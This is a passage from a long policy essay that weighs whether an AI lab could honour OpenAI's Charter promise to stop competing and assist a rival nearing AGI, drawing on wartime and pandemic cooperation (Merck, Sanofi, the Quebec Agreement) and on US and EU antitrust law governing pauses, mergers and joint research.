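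The delay is still discouraging, because conditions were so favourable. J&J had a finished product, Merck knew how to make vaccines, and taxpayers were paying for the equipment. An AI lab that joined a rival's unfinished research project would have few of these advantages. But a vaccine plant needs special equipment and a regulator's approval before it can ship anything, while a data centre that is already running, like the one SpaceX rented to Anthropic, needs neither.

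### Sanofi kept its own vaccine

The French drug maker Sanofi agreed to help produce a rival's Covid-19 vaccine without giving up its own. In December 2020, Sanofi and its British partner GSK reported that their vaccine had produced too weak an immune response in older people. On 27 January 2021, Sanofi said it would bottle and package 125 million doses of the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Charlton (2021), in *France's Sanofi to help rival Pfizer-BioNTech make vaccines*, called the decision unusual and potentially groundbreaking. The French government had been pressing Sanofi to open its factories to rivals, according to SunStar, and the company did not disclose the financial terms.

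Sanofi planned to start work on the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine in June at its Frankfurt site (Morris, 2021, *Pfizer's competitors are lining up to make its COVID-19 vaccine*). Novartis made a similar agreement at about the same time. European regulators approved the Frankfurt site in September, seven and a half months after the announcement. By then, Europe had more doses than it needed (Meyer, 2021, *Its COVID-19 vaccine bogged down in trials, Sanofi to manufacture BioNTech/Pfizer doses*). Frankfurt and another newly approved German plant were together to make an extra 50 million doses by the end of the year.

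Meanwhile, Sanofi kept competing. It started a new late-stage trial of its own vaccine in May, and in August it agreed to pay $3.2 billion for Translate Bio, which was working on the same kind of technology as BioNTech. Sanofi was also already BioNTech's partner as well as its rival. They had worked together on cancer treatments since 2015, and Sanofi had invested €80 million in BioNTech in 2019.

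Sanofi could help a rival and continue its own project because the help used a production line and left its researchers free. An AI lab with spare chips could do the same, but it would keep only the "assist" half of the Charter's promise, and the leader would have as many competitors as before.

### Britain turns down a partnership in 1941

The atomic bomb is a better comparison for AGI, because nobody knew for certain it would work. Cooperation on it also began with a refusal. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, not the tons most people assumed. A government committee code-named MAUD spent a year checking this and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. British scientists were then ahead of the Americans in theory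 and experiment, but they knew only the United States had the factories for a project this size.

In October 1941 President Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, suggesting that their countries' work on the atomic bomb might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill replied two months later, saying only that he and his advisers were considering it. In *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the project, Lee (2022) reads Roosevelt's letter as an offer of a nearly equal partnership and ranks the cool reply among Churchill's more serious mistakes in dealing with the Americans.

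Churchill hesitated partly because he was disappointed by how little the United States was doing for Britain's war. He had also earlier been reluctant to trade scientific secrets unless he got something definite in return. Some British scientists wanted to cooperate but saw that sharing their work could mean losing control of it. A lab that thinks it has the best ideas might reason the same way today.

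The British lead disappeared within months. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States put far more people and money into its project. In June 1942 Churchill proposed pooling all information on equal terms, but Roosevelt was no longer interested. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, now code-named Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger.

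Now the Americans refused. The US Army took over their project under General Leslie Groves and imposed strict security. *The British Mission*, a short history by the British defence scientist Fakley, says the exchange shrank until it covered little more than one method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to restrict what Britain received, even if that slowed the American work. The British stopped sending information and scientists in retaliation, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. Groves's project was by now so far ahead that its managers cared more about control than about the time the British could save them.

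### Tube Alloys joins the Manhattan Project

Britain looked into building a bomb alone and concluded that it could not finish one in time to affect the war in Europe. So Churchill went back to Roosevelt, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement, which restored cooperation on mostly American terms. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of the results after the war. According to Lee, Churchill also agreed to an American commander for the landings in Normandy.

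When the two sides exchanged progress reports, the scale of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, staggered the British. Its estimated total cost was already over $1 billion, while Britain had spent about half a million pounds in 1943. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and now advised the British, decided that his country's first duty was to help the Americans and abandon any wartime project at home.

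Few people went from Britain. Fakley lists 19 British team members at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and counts about 35 at Berkeley in California, where Ernest Lawrence's group was separating uranium with magnets. Lee puts the number at Los Alamos at up to about 30. About 16 more arrived in December 1943 to review the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers, and most left the next month. At its peak, the whole project employed about a thousandth of the American population, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

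The first of the group reached Los Alamos in December 1943, four months after the agreement. The Americans spread them across existing teams but excluded them from work on the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, the other material that could fuel a bomb. Six of the 19 led joint groups. Frisch's team measured how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. James Tuck, who arrived in spring 1944, proposed shaped explosive charges that could squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides.

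Los Alamos benefited because it lacked particular knowledge, such as how shock waves from conventional explosives behave, and the British sent people who had it. The British gaseous diffusion experts helped less. By the time they arrived, the companies building the plant had fixed their schedules and could not adopt British proposals that required major changes. The experts also offended their hosts by predicting that the plant would not be in full production before the end of 1946. It was producing enriched uranium by June 1945. But the experts' report did help persuade Groves to lower the plant's target and finish the enrichment elsewhere.

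### How much time did the British save?

Opinions of the British contribution to the Manhattan Project range from "practically nil", a phrase Lee quotes from the project's official history, to "absolutely essential". Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, used the second phrase about the British contribution to his own division, and thought the final weapon might well have been less efficient without it. Groves called British help "helpful but not vital". Lee concludes that the United States would have built a bomb before Germany even without that help, but that the scientists Britain sent mattered far more than their numbers suggest. Historians quoted in *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) also say the small numbers at Los Alamos are misleading.

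None of these judgements includes a figure in months, and Fakley thinks the contribution can't be measured objectively. He also notes that nobody disputes how much Britain gained from taking part.

Separating the work done at Los Alamos from what Britain had passed on earlier resolves some of the disagreement. Bruno Rossi, a physicist at Los Alamos, said the plutonium bomb could not have exploded in August 1945 without Tuck. Even if he was right, the uranium bomb used a simpler design that did not need Tuck's charges, and the Americans finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other. The scientists who came after Quebec may therefore have had more effect on how many bombs the United States had in August 1945 than on when it had its first.

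The earlier help probably saved more time. Ord describes an American programme stuck for years in a badly run committee with little money. For two years the Americans did not realise that a uranium bomb would work only with fast neutrons, until the British pointed it out. The British also sent over the MAUD report, but the head of the committee filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in August 1941 and learned that they had not seen it. He explained the results to Lawrence, who joined him in pressing Washington to act. On 9 October, the government's chief science administrator, who now had the British data, briefed Roosevelt. *Churchill's Bomb*, in the London Review of Books, includes an imagined history in which Churchill kept the Birmingham calculations secret, the Americans never started,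 and Britain alone had the bomb in 1947.

That probably overstates the effect, since the attack on Pearl Harbor might have pushed the Americans into a large programme anyway. In that case the British reports saved a few months; otherwise they could have saved a year or more. Britain provided this help for free, two years before it gave up its own project. The help consisted of a few results and someone who could make people understand them, and it was so valuable because the Americans had barely begun. A lab that has spent billions on training models would probably not have missed anything so basic.

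### What Britain got in return

Britain received no payment for its scientists, and it even bore the cost of about 5,000 tons of nickel powder that a Welsh company supplied for the gaseous diffusion plant. It wanted the knowledge to build its own bomb later and a say over how the Americans used theirs, and for a while it got both. In July 1945 a British representative formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, as the Quebec Agreement required.

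Four months later, the two governments replaced the consent requirement with a promise of "prior consultation". Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war, but the agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successors after he died, and American officials could not find their copy. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred foreigners from nuclear secrets. According to Piccolo, British scientists could no longer read reports they had written. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

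A helper that accepts promises about how the leader will use AGI has the same problem. Britain's right of consent lasted only until the United States no longer needed Britain, and the promises depended on one president, who could die or leave office. Shares or board seats would last longer than one person's word, although even a contract would not have protected Britain from an act of Congress.

The collaboration also hurt the Americans. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Bethe considered him one of the most valuable people in the division. Fuchs thus gave a third competitor some of the Americans' best work. American scientists also spied for the Soviets, so keeping the British out would not have prevented every leak.

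### Which conditions hold for AI labs?

| | Merck, 2021 | Sanofi, 2021 | Britain, 1941 | Britain, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the time | Its vaccines had failed | Its vaccine faced delays | Ahead in theory | Far behind |
| Stopped its own project? | Yes, before agreeing to help | No | No, and let the offer drift | Yes, for the rest of the war |
| Kind of work | Production | Production | Discovery | Mostly discovery and design |
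| Government's role | Paid for equipment and speeded up supplies | Pressed the company to help | Ran the project | Ran the project |
| What the helper received | Up to $268.8 million for its factories | Undisclosed terms | Nothing | Knowledge and a temporary say over use |
| Time until help was usable | 7 to 10 months for vials | 7½ months | No joint project | About 4 months until the first arrivals |

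Merck and Britain each gave up a project that they no longer expected to win. Merck's vaccines had failed, and Britain's bomb would have come too late. The Charter requires more, because a lab would have to stop while it still had a real chance of building AGI first or soon after. Britain was in roughly that position in 1941 and did not take up the offer.

A lab's knowledge is most useful to the leader when the lab is close behind, but that is also when it is least willing to stop its own project. By the time it is willing, its research has become the dwindling asset Anderson described. Chips lose value much more slowly, and a lab that has fallen a year behind may still own or rent a huge data centre. So the most likely helper is a lab whose models have disappointed, and the most useful thing it can offer is compute. xAI fits this fairly well, except that it kept training its own models elsewhere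 after its old data centre went to Anthropic.

How much a rival can help also depends on the kind of work. Drug makers could lend a factory because the recipe was complete. A lab could similarly run a finished model for the leader's customers, which would free the leader's chips for research or testing. Helping to build the model would be more like joining Los Alamos, where a few people with rare skills made a difference but a larger group that arrived after the main decisions could do much less.

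Governments could arrange this more easily than companies can. Roosevelt and Churchill could commit two countries' scientists. Most of the British scientists were already doing war work, and their government could move them between projects. American officials could pay Merck's bills, and governments cleared some pandemic partnerships under competition law. For now, a lab that wanted to help a rival would have to find its own money and persuade its own staff, who can resign.

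In the wartime and pandemic cases, the helpers and the leader also faced a common threat, either Germany or the virus. AI labs disagree about how dangerous their technology is and whether the danger comes from the technology or from one another. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb's development as a guide to AI, because the world was then at war and the competitors were governments rather than companies.

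Merck also sold many other medicines, so it could drop a Covid-19 vaccine without endangering the company. Google could in principle stop building frontier models and still have its search and advertising business. But models are most of the business at OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI, which made the promise, is one of the companies that would find it hardest to keep.

### The refusals nobody hears about

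These cases probably make such help look more common than it is. Companies that agree to help a rival announce it, and the president may praise them on television, but those that decline usually say nothing, and those that never consider helping leave no record. Churchill's hesitation is known because historians have spent decades studying government archives. Much of the detail about OpenAI's merger talks with Anthropic in 2023 came out only because Musk sued OpenAI.

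Announcements also get more attention than results. The White House called the Merck deal historic on the day it was signed. The arbitration appeared later in securities filings, and people who remember the announcement may not know that the Durham plant had produced nothing for sale.

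## Would competition law allow it?

In the wartime and pandemic cases, governments arranged much of the help between rivals and could remove legal obstacles to it. Two AI companies acting by themselves would have to comply with competition law, which exists to keep rivals competing. A lab could lawfully stop on its own, and it could probably rent its chips to a rival or test the rival's models. The serious legal risk is in two labs agreeing that one of them will stop.

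### How American law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US competition (antitrust) law since 1890, outlaws contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a company that promises its chips to one customer can't sell those chips to another. Courts therefore prohibit only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of identifying them.

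Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without asking whether they did any good, mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output, which means producing or developing less. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" that courts ordinarily need not look further. A plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed.

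Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The defendants can then show that the agreement also helped competition, perhaps by producing a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the choice of rule often decides the outcome.

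Courts also allow some restraints that would be illegal on their own if they are a reasonable part of a legitimate deal. These are called ancillary restraints. For instance, someone who sells a bakery can promise not to open another one across the street, because otherwise few people would buy it.

Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage, and each company in the agreement may have to pay the whole sum. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department can prosecute executives for clear per se violations.

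### Stopping alone

A lab that stops competing on its own doesn't break Section 1, because the law requires an agreement. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to OpenAI's promise. He thinks a bare commitment to stop competing might count as a unilateral act, even if it reduced output as much as an illegal agreement would. The subscribers who sued four labs in September 2026 over an alleged joint slowdown don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

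A public statement can still cause legal trouble if it invites rivals to respond. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has brought cases over such invitations even when nobody accepted. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using a call with stock analysts to tell its main rival how the two could end a price war. The Charter looks safer because it offers to help a rival on the sole condition that the rival be careful.

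In practice, a lab would find it hard to know when to stop, because the leader holds the best evidence. If OpenAI asked to inspect the leader's models and then stopped a month later, a court could infer that the two had an understanding. To be sure of acting alone, a lab would have to rely on public information.

### Agreeing to stop

OpenAI also promises to assist the leader, which it could do only with the leader's consent. Felstead says that once the labs carried out the promise, a court might find that they had agreed to restrict output, because OpenAI, in coordination with a competitor, would be developing and releasing less. He does not predict who would win such a case, because the Charter leaves so much open.

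The legal risk depends heavily on the form of the agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a similar scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but a contract between the labs to pause might be illegal per se. Separate contracts with an independent auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still stop work at another. Having an independent panel decide when OpenAI's promise took effect might also make that promise easier to defend.

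Felstead also points out that the things that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, help to prove that an agreement exists. The Charter's promise has the same problem. A written trigger and a contract barring the helper from restarting would give the leader something to rely on, but they would also give a plaintiff evidence to sue.

The labs' best defense would be that the helper's agreement to stop its own project is ancillary to the help it gives. Suppose 200 of the helper's researchers join the leader's project and learn its training recipe. The leader could reasonably ask the helper not to train a competing model with what they learn. A ban that ended with the project and covered only frontier training would be easier to defend than a permanent one. But a plaintiff could reply that the helper could keep those researchers away from its own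 project and go on competing. The labs' argument is weakest when the help consists of chips, because Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing Gemini.

### Can a lab plead safety?

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the reason OpenAI gives for its promise. It could rely on *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

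The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so a company can argue that its agreement helps competition but not that competition is harmful. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can prove their claims, quotes the ruling that the rule of reason supports no defence built on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". OpenAI's clause comes very close to that assumption, since its stated purpose is to prevent a competitive race that leaves too little time for safety. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about benefits for college athletes, the Court again declined to accept a social goal as an excuse for a restraint.

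Some antitrust lawyers would object to weighing safety even if the precedent allowed it. One antitrust specialist surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that balancing lost competition against other benefits was beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and could lead them to consider many other social and economic goals.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. A client who hires a cheap engineer at least chose the engineer. But the people who later cross the bridge did not, and the engineers' society still lost its case.

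A narrower defence has a better chance. Two labs could argue that joint testing gave customers a more reliable model, since quality counts as a benefit to competition. They would have to prove this without relying on the claim that racing is dangerous. The defence suits help with testing much better than a promise to leave the market.

Safety standards are another possible route. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, notes that private organisations already set standards such as building codes and standards for electrical products. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) argues that a professional body for AI engineers could plausibly get rule-of-reason treatment for a ban on building unsafe AI, though it does not claim that the ban would survive that review. The body's rule would have to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge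 a model's safety, without directly affecting price or output. One company's promise to stop producing would not qualify, because it would directly affect output.

### What the 1984 research law protects

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because companies feared that joint research would bring antitrust suits. In 1993 it extended the law to cover joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. Partners who defeat a suit can sometimes recover their legal costs.

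The definition of a joint venture covers theoretical work, experiments, prototypes, testing and the exchange of research results, so it would include most of the help in the Charter's "assist" half. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead's longer paper, finds that joint work on safety tests would probably qualify. But the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to people making or carrying out a contract, so labs that cooperated informally might not get it.

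The Act gives the "stop" half much less protection. It does not cover agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products, or that divide markets between them. Felstead concludes that it excludes output restrictions, and therefore probably agreed pauses too. The Act's exclusion of agreements that limit a member's other research affects the promise even more directly. It applies unless the limit is reasonably necessary to protect the secrets or results of the joint work.

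Under that exception, a helper whose researchers had seen the leader's recipe might be able to agree not to run a competing project for as long as the recipe was valuable. A helper that had only rented out chips could not use the exception, because it would have learned no secrets that needed protecting. SEMATECH, the chip makers' alliance, never needed the exception, because its members went on designing and selling competing chips.

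### A merger, or a deal that looks like one

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if a company gives them away. Courts don't treat mergers as illegal per se, so two labs that merged could argue that the merger had benefits, but labs that only agreed that one would stop competing might not be allowed to make that argument.

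Companies must notify both agencies of deals above a threshold, about $134 million in 2026, and then wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more documents, the wait lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied them. Investigations of large deals often take about a year, which would be half of the Charter's suggested two-year window. The Justice Department has introduced a new model timing agreement to help its staff focus on the key issues early, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*.

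The agencies measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Suppose three leading labs each have 25 per cent of a market and five smaller ones have 5 per cent each. The index is 3 × 25² + 5 × 5² = 2,000. If two of the leaders merged, it would rise to 3,250. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A leader buying one of the small labs would also meet that test, because the index would rise by 250.

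The companies could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that today's market shares exaggerate how strong the helper will be, which might work for a lab whose recent models had failed. The failing-firm defence would apply only if the helper was about to collapse and had no other reasonable buyer. American courts have rarely, if ever, let claimed efficiencies save an otherwise illegal merger. The law therefore makes it easiest to absorb a lab that has already lost, which is also the kind of lab most likely to be willing to help.

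The agencies' usual remedy could also defeat the purpose of the promise. When two drug companies developing similar medicines merge, the FTC often makes them sell one of the medicines to another company. If it made the merged lab sell the helper's training project, a third lab would probably buy it and become a stronger competitor.

Some companies have obtained a rival's team without buying the rival, as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which catalogues links between AI companies, describes the deal as a non-exclusive licence combined with the transfer of the founders and core researchers, while Character.AI remained nominally independent. US merger notification rules generally don't cover hiring or non-exclusive licences. They also exempt non-voting shares, such as Meta's 49 per cent stake in Scale AI.

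The antitrust agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report. By late 2024 the FTC had opened inquiries into the largest AI investments and partnerships, according to Brattle's *Generative AI Drawing the US Battle Lines* (2024). In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said it would look at deals in which one company hires another's staff instead of buying the company.

European authorities have gone further. In March 2024, Microsoft licensed the technology of the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. That September, Britain's competition authority ruled that taking over the team and its know-how amounted to a merger, but it cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. A leading lab that hired 200 researchers from a close rival could expect a much harder review.

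A helper that wanted a say in the leader's safety decisions probably couldn't put an executive on the leader's board if it still sold its own models. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person, or two representatives of the same company, from sitting on the boards of competing corporations above a modest size. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. Rights to inspect the leader's work would be legally safer, provided the inspectors didn't pass on prices or launch dates.

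### Europe: when a promise becomes an agreement

European Union (EU) rules apply to American labs when their conduct affects trade in the EU. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Some agreements, such as limits on output, are illegal because of their purpose (restrictions "by object"), so the authorities need not prove any effect. Article 101(3) allows an agreement whose benefits outweigh its harm, much as the rule of reason does, but the burden of proof is on the companies. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

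*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) gives the most detailed analysis of OpenAI's clause under these rules. Article 101 does not apply to the promise itself if OpenAI really decided on it alone. If other labs published similar promises in response, the European Commission, which enforces the rules, could decide that the labs had reached an understanding through public announcements. Such an understanding can be illegal before anybody acts on it. In 2016 the Commission took a preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the rules by announcing future price rises, even though they had no direct agreement.

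Hua and Belfield therefore advise labs not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause, though a lab may still copy it on its own initiative. The clause could do little about a close race unless several labs adopted it, but labs take a legal risk if they ask one another to do so.

They then consider two ways of carrying out the promise. In the non-collaborative version, the helper slows its work, puts researchers on leave or moves them to safety research, all without consulting the leader. This is lawful if the helper decides independently, but even discussing timing with the leader could turn the decision into an agreement. In the collaborative version, the labs work together, and their lawyers must look for an exemption from competition law.

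Joint research can qualify for an automatic exemption. Hua and Belfield used the 2010 rules, under which competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent. They expected a leader to have a strong position already, so the labs might exceed the limit. The regulation that replaced those rules in July 2023 runs until mid-2035 and keeps the 25 per cent limit. It also lets the Commission withdraw the exemption from an agreement that would substantially restrict competition in innovation, so two labs with small sales but a large lead in research could lose it.

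The European exemption is more favourable than the American Act to the "stop" half of the promise in one respect, because it lets partners agree not to compete with the joint project while it lasts. Two labs below the 25 per cent threshold could therefore agree that the helper would suspend its own AGI project. The exemption doesn't let partners limit each other's research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work is over. The labs would normally also have to give each other full access to the final results, which a leader with a dangerous model might refuse to do.

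Labs above the limit need an individual assessment. According to Hua and Belfield, the danger is greatest if both labs could have built advanced AI independently, were already close to launching it, and faced only weak remaining competitors. A helper that met the Charter's suggested trigger and had a real chance of succeeding on its own would meet at least the first two conditions. The concern is much smaller if neither lab could have succeeded alone.

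To justify the agreement under Article 101(3), the labs would have to show a direct link between their cooperation and a benefit such as a safer model. Hua and Belfield think this would be hard, because competition authorities generally believe that races give customers better products. The EU's competition chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The labs would also have to show that customers would get a fair share of the benefit, that enough competition would remain, and that a less drastic step, such as more auditing, wouldn't have worked.

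That last condition creates what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22. The agreement is easier to justify when more rivals keep racing, but it then does less to slow the race. They recommend weakening the race without ending it, and expect this to happen anyway because some labs will never join.

They also advise the helper to act early, when it is still far from AGI and helping would reduce competition less. Moving staff early also fits the evidence on ramp-up time, since newcomers are more useful when more work remains. But years before AGI, nobody can be sure which lab will lead, so an early helper is more likely to choose the wrong one.

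Hua and Belfield's other main suggestion is to move the helper's researchers into AI safety instead of shutting down its development. The helper would then remain an AI company, and the two labs could bring complementary skills to the project. This reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because if the labs agreed on the move, the helper would still have promised a competitor that it would leave the race. They therefore prefer that the helper make the decision alone. If it can't, they suggest that the labs base their argument on cost savings, which are easier to prove than safety gains.

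### Help that speeds up a product

The best argument for the labs is that bringing a product to customers sooner is good for competition. The EU's 2023 regulation lists a quicker launch among the benefits of joint research, and the US agencies mentioned faster products in the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1985 that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". This argument works well when a lab helps a competitor without promising to stop competing. For example, a leader that rents more chips can do more research without any lab leaving the market.

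It works less well when the helper also stops its own project. In the earlier example, the leader would reach AGI after 12 months, the helper after 15 and a third lab after 21. If the helper stops and its help saves two months, customers get the first AGI system in month 10 but have only one supplier until month 21. Without the deal they would have had two from month 15, so they lose six months of competition and have one fewer supplier after that.

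If the third lab were 16 months away, the deal would leave customers with one supplier instead of two for only one month, so it would be much easier to defend. It would also do less for safety, because the leader would have only three more months to spare than if nobody had stopped, rather than eight.

The labs would have to prove that the help saved time. Their lawyers could point to Google's merged AI lab, which had a competitive model within a year, but a plaintiff could point to the fall in inventors' output after takeovers. The labs would face a more serious difficulty if the leader spent every spare month on testing. It would then launch in month 21, just before the third lab and nine months later than without the promise. The Charter was designed to make that outcome possible, but a plaintiff would present it as proof that the labs restricted output.

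### Legal risk by form of help

The ratings below are rough judgements for two of the three leading labs. Except in the first two rows and the merger, they are for a helper that makes no promise to stop its own work.

| Form | United States | European Union | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper stops alone | No agreement, so outside Section 1 | Outside Article 101 | Very low |
| Helper agrees to stop and gives no help | Probably an output restriction, illegal per se | Probably illegal by object | Very high |
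| Safety work only | Rule of reason; the 1984 Act may limit damages | Easier to justify if the skills are complementary | Low |
| Compute | Ordinary supply contract | Ordinary supply contract | Low |
| Money | Low for a loan; Section 7 may apply to shares | Merger review if the helper gains control | Low to moderate |
| Know-how | Rule of reason; an exclusive licence may need notification | Automatic exemption for joint research up to a 25% share | Moderate |
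| Staff | Rule of reason; agencies may examine a whole-team transfer as an acquisition | A team with its technology may count as a merger | Moderate to high |
| Joint venture for AGI | Sections 1 and 7; the 1984 Act covers the joint research | Research exemption or merger review | High |
| Full merger | Section 7, with a presumption of harm | Merger review | High |

The views of some practising lawyers support the low rating for safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the public argument about antitrust suggests. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of this work, but he suspects that fear of regulators may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

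Adding a promise to stop would raise the risk in every row from safety work to the joint venture. It would raise it most for compute and money, because the leader can use those while the helper keeps competing. The helper could lower the risk by stopping first, for its own stated reasons and without talking to the leader, and later offering the leader its idle chips on ordinary commercial terms. A court could still infer an agreement if the labs had discussed the stop beforehand, or if the leader got the chips far more cheaply than anyone else could have.

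## Would governments clear the legal path?

Governments can lower the legal risk of a stop-and-assist promise in several ways, from publishing guidelines to arranging a merger themselves. Felstead argued in March 2026 that policymakers already have the tools to ease labs' fear of antitrust law. The United States has used most of these tools for drug makers, cybersecurity firms and weapons manufacturers. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies asked Washington for legal protection to slow down together, and most officials who answered were hostile. OpenAI's promise would instead need permission for one lab to stop competing and strengthen another, and no lab appears to have publicly asked for that.

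### Guidelines the agencies withdrew

The mildest tool is a guideline, in which the antitrust agencies explain how they would judge a type of agreement. The FTC and the Justice Department had one for collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew it as out of date without replacing it. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, was then a minority commissioner and voted against the withdrawal.

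The old guidelines would have helped two labs that wanted to do research together. The agencies said they would rarely challenge joint research if at least three other independent projects had the means and the incentive to do similar work. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If two of the five worked together, three would remain, just enough to meet that test. But the agencies' assurance did not cover agreements that courts condemn per se, so the guidelines would have helped with the "assist" half of the promise but not the "stop" half.

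In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors. Public comments were due by 24 April (Abbott 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Abbott was one of several commenters who urged the agencies to address AI. By the summer the agencies had issued nothing on AI security, and in November antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance.

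Even good guidance would only cover how federal agencies intend to act. Customers and competitors could still sue, and so could states under their own laws.

### Advance clearance and the 2020 antibody letter

A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, but in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

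Six drug makers used the fast procedure that summer: Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GlaxoSmithKline. They were working on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that stop the virus from infecting cells, and nobody knew whose would work. Because antibody factories take a long time to prepare, the companies wanted to share information about their plants, raw materials and supplies before regulators had approved any of the antibodies, so that a successful one could go into production sooner. On 23 July 2020 the department said it did not intend to challenge the plan. In September Lilly and Amgen announced that Amgen would help make Lilly's antibodies, and regulators authorised the first of these antibodies in November.

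The clearance was narrow. The companies promised not to share prices or input costs, and the arrangement was to last only as long as the pandemic. The plan did not require any of them to drop its own antibody. The letter recorded only the department's intentions at the time, which could have changed, and it did not protect the companies from lawsuits by others.

A letter like this could suit a lab that wanted to lend a rival chips or safety researchers. It would suit the Charter's clause less well, because the department considers only actual proposals. OpenAI would have to choose a rival and agree on terms before requesting a letter, so the two labs would do their most delicate negotiating without knowing the department's view. The department also makes the requests public, so investors on both sides would learn of the plan while they could still fight it.

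Labs that sell in Europe would need to settle the legal question there too. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, overstates a little in writing that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver of the kind Amodei wants in the United States, since the European Commission can send a comfort letter. It sent one in April 2020 to makers of generic medicines who were trying to prevent hospital shortages, but that letter, too, was permission to supply more.

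### An exemption from Congress

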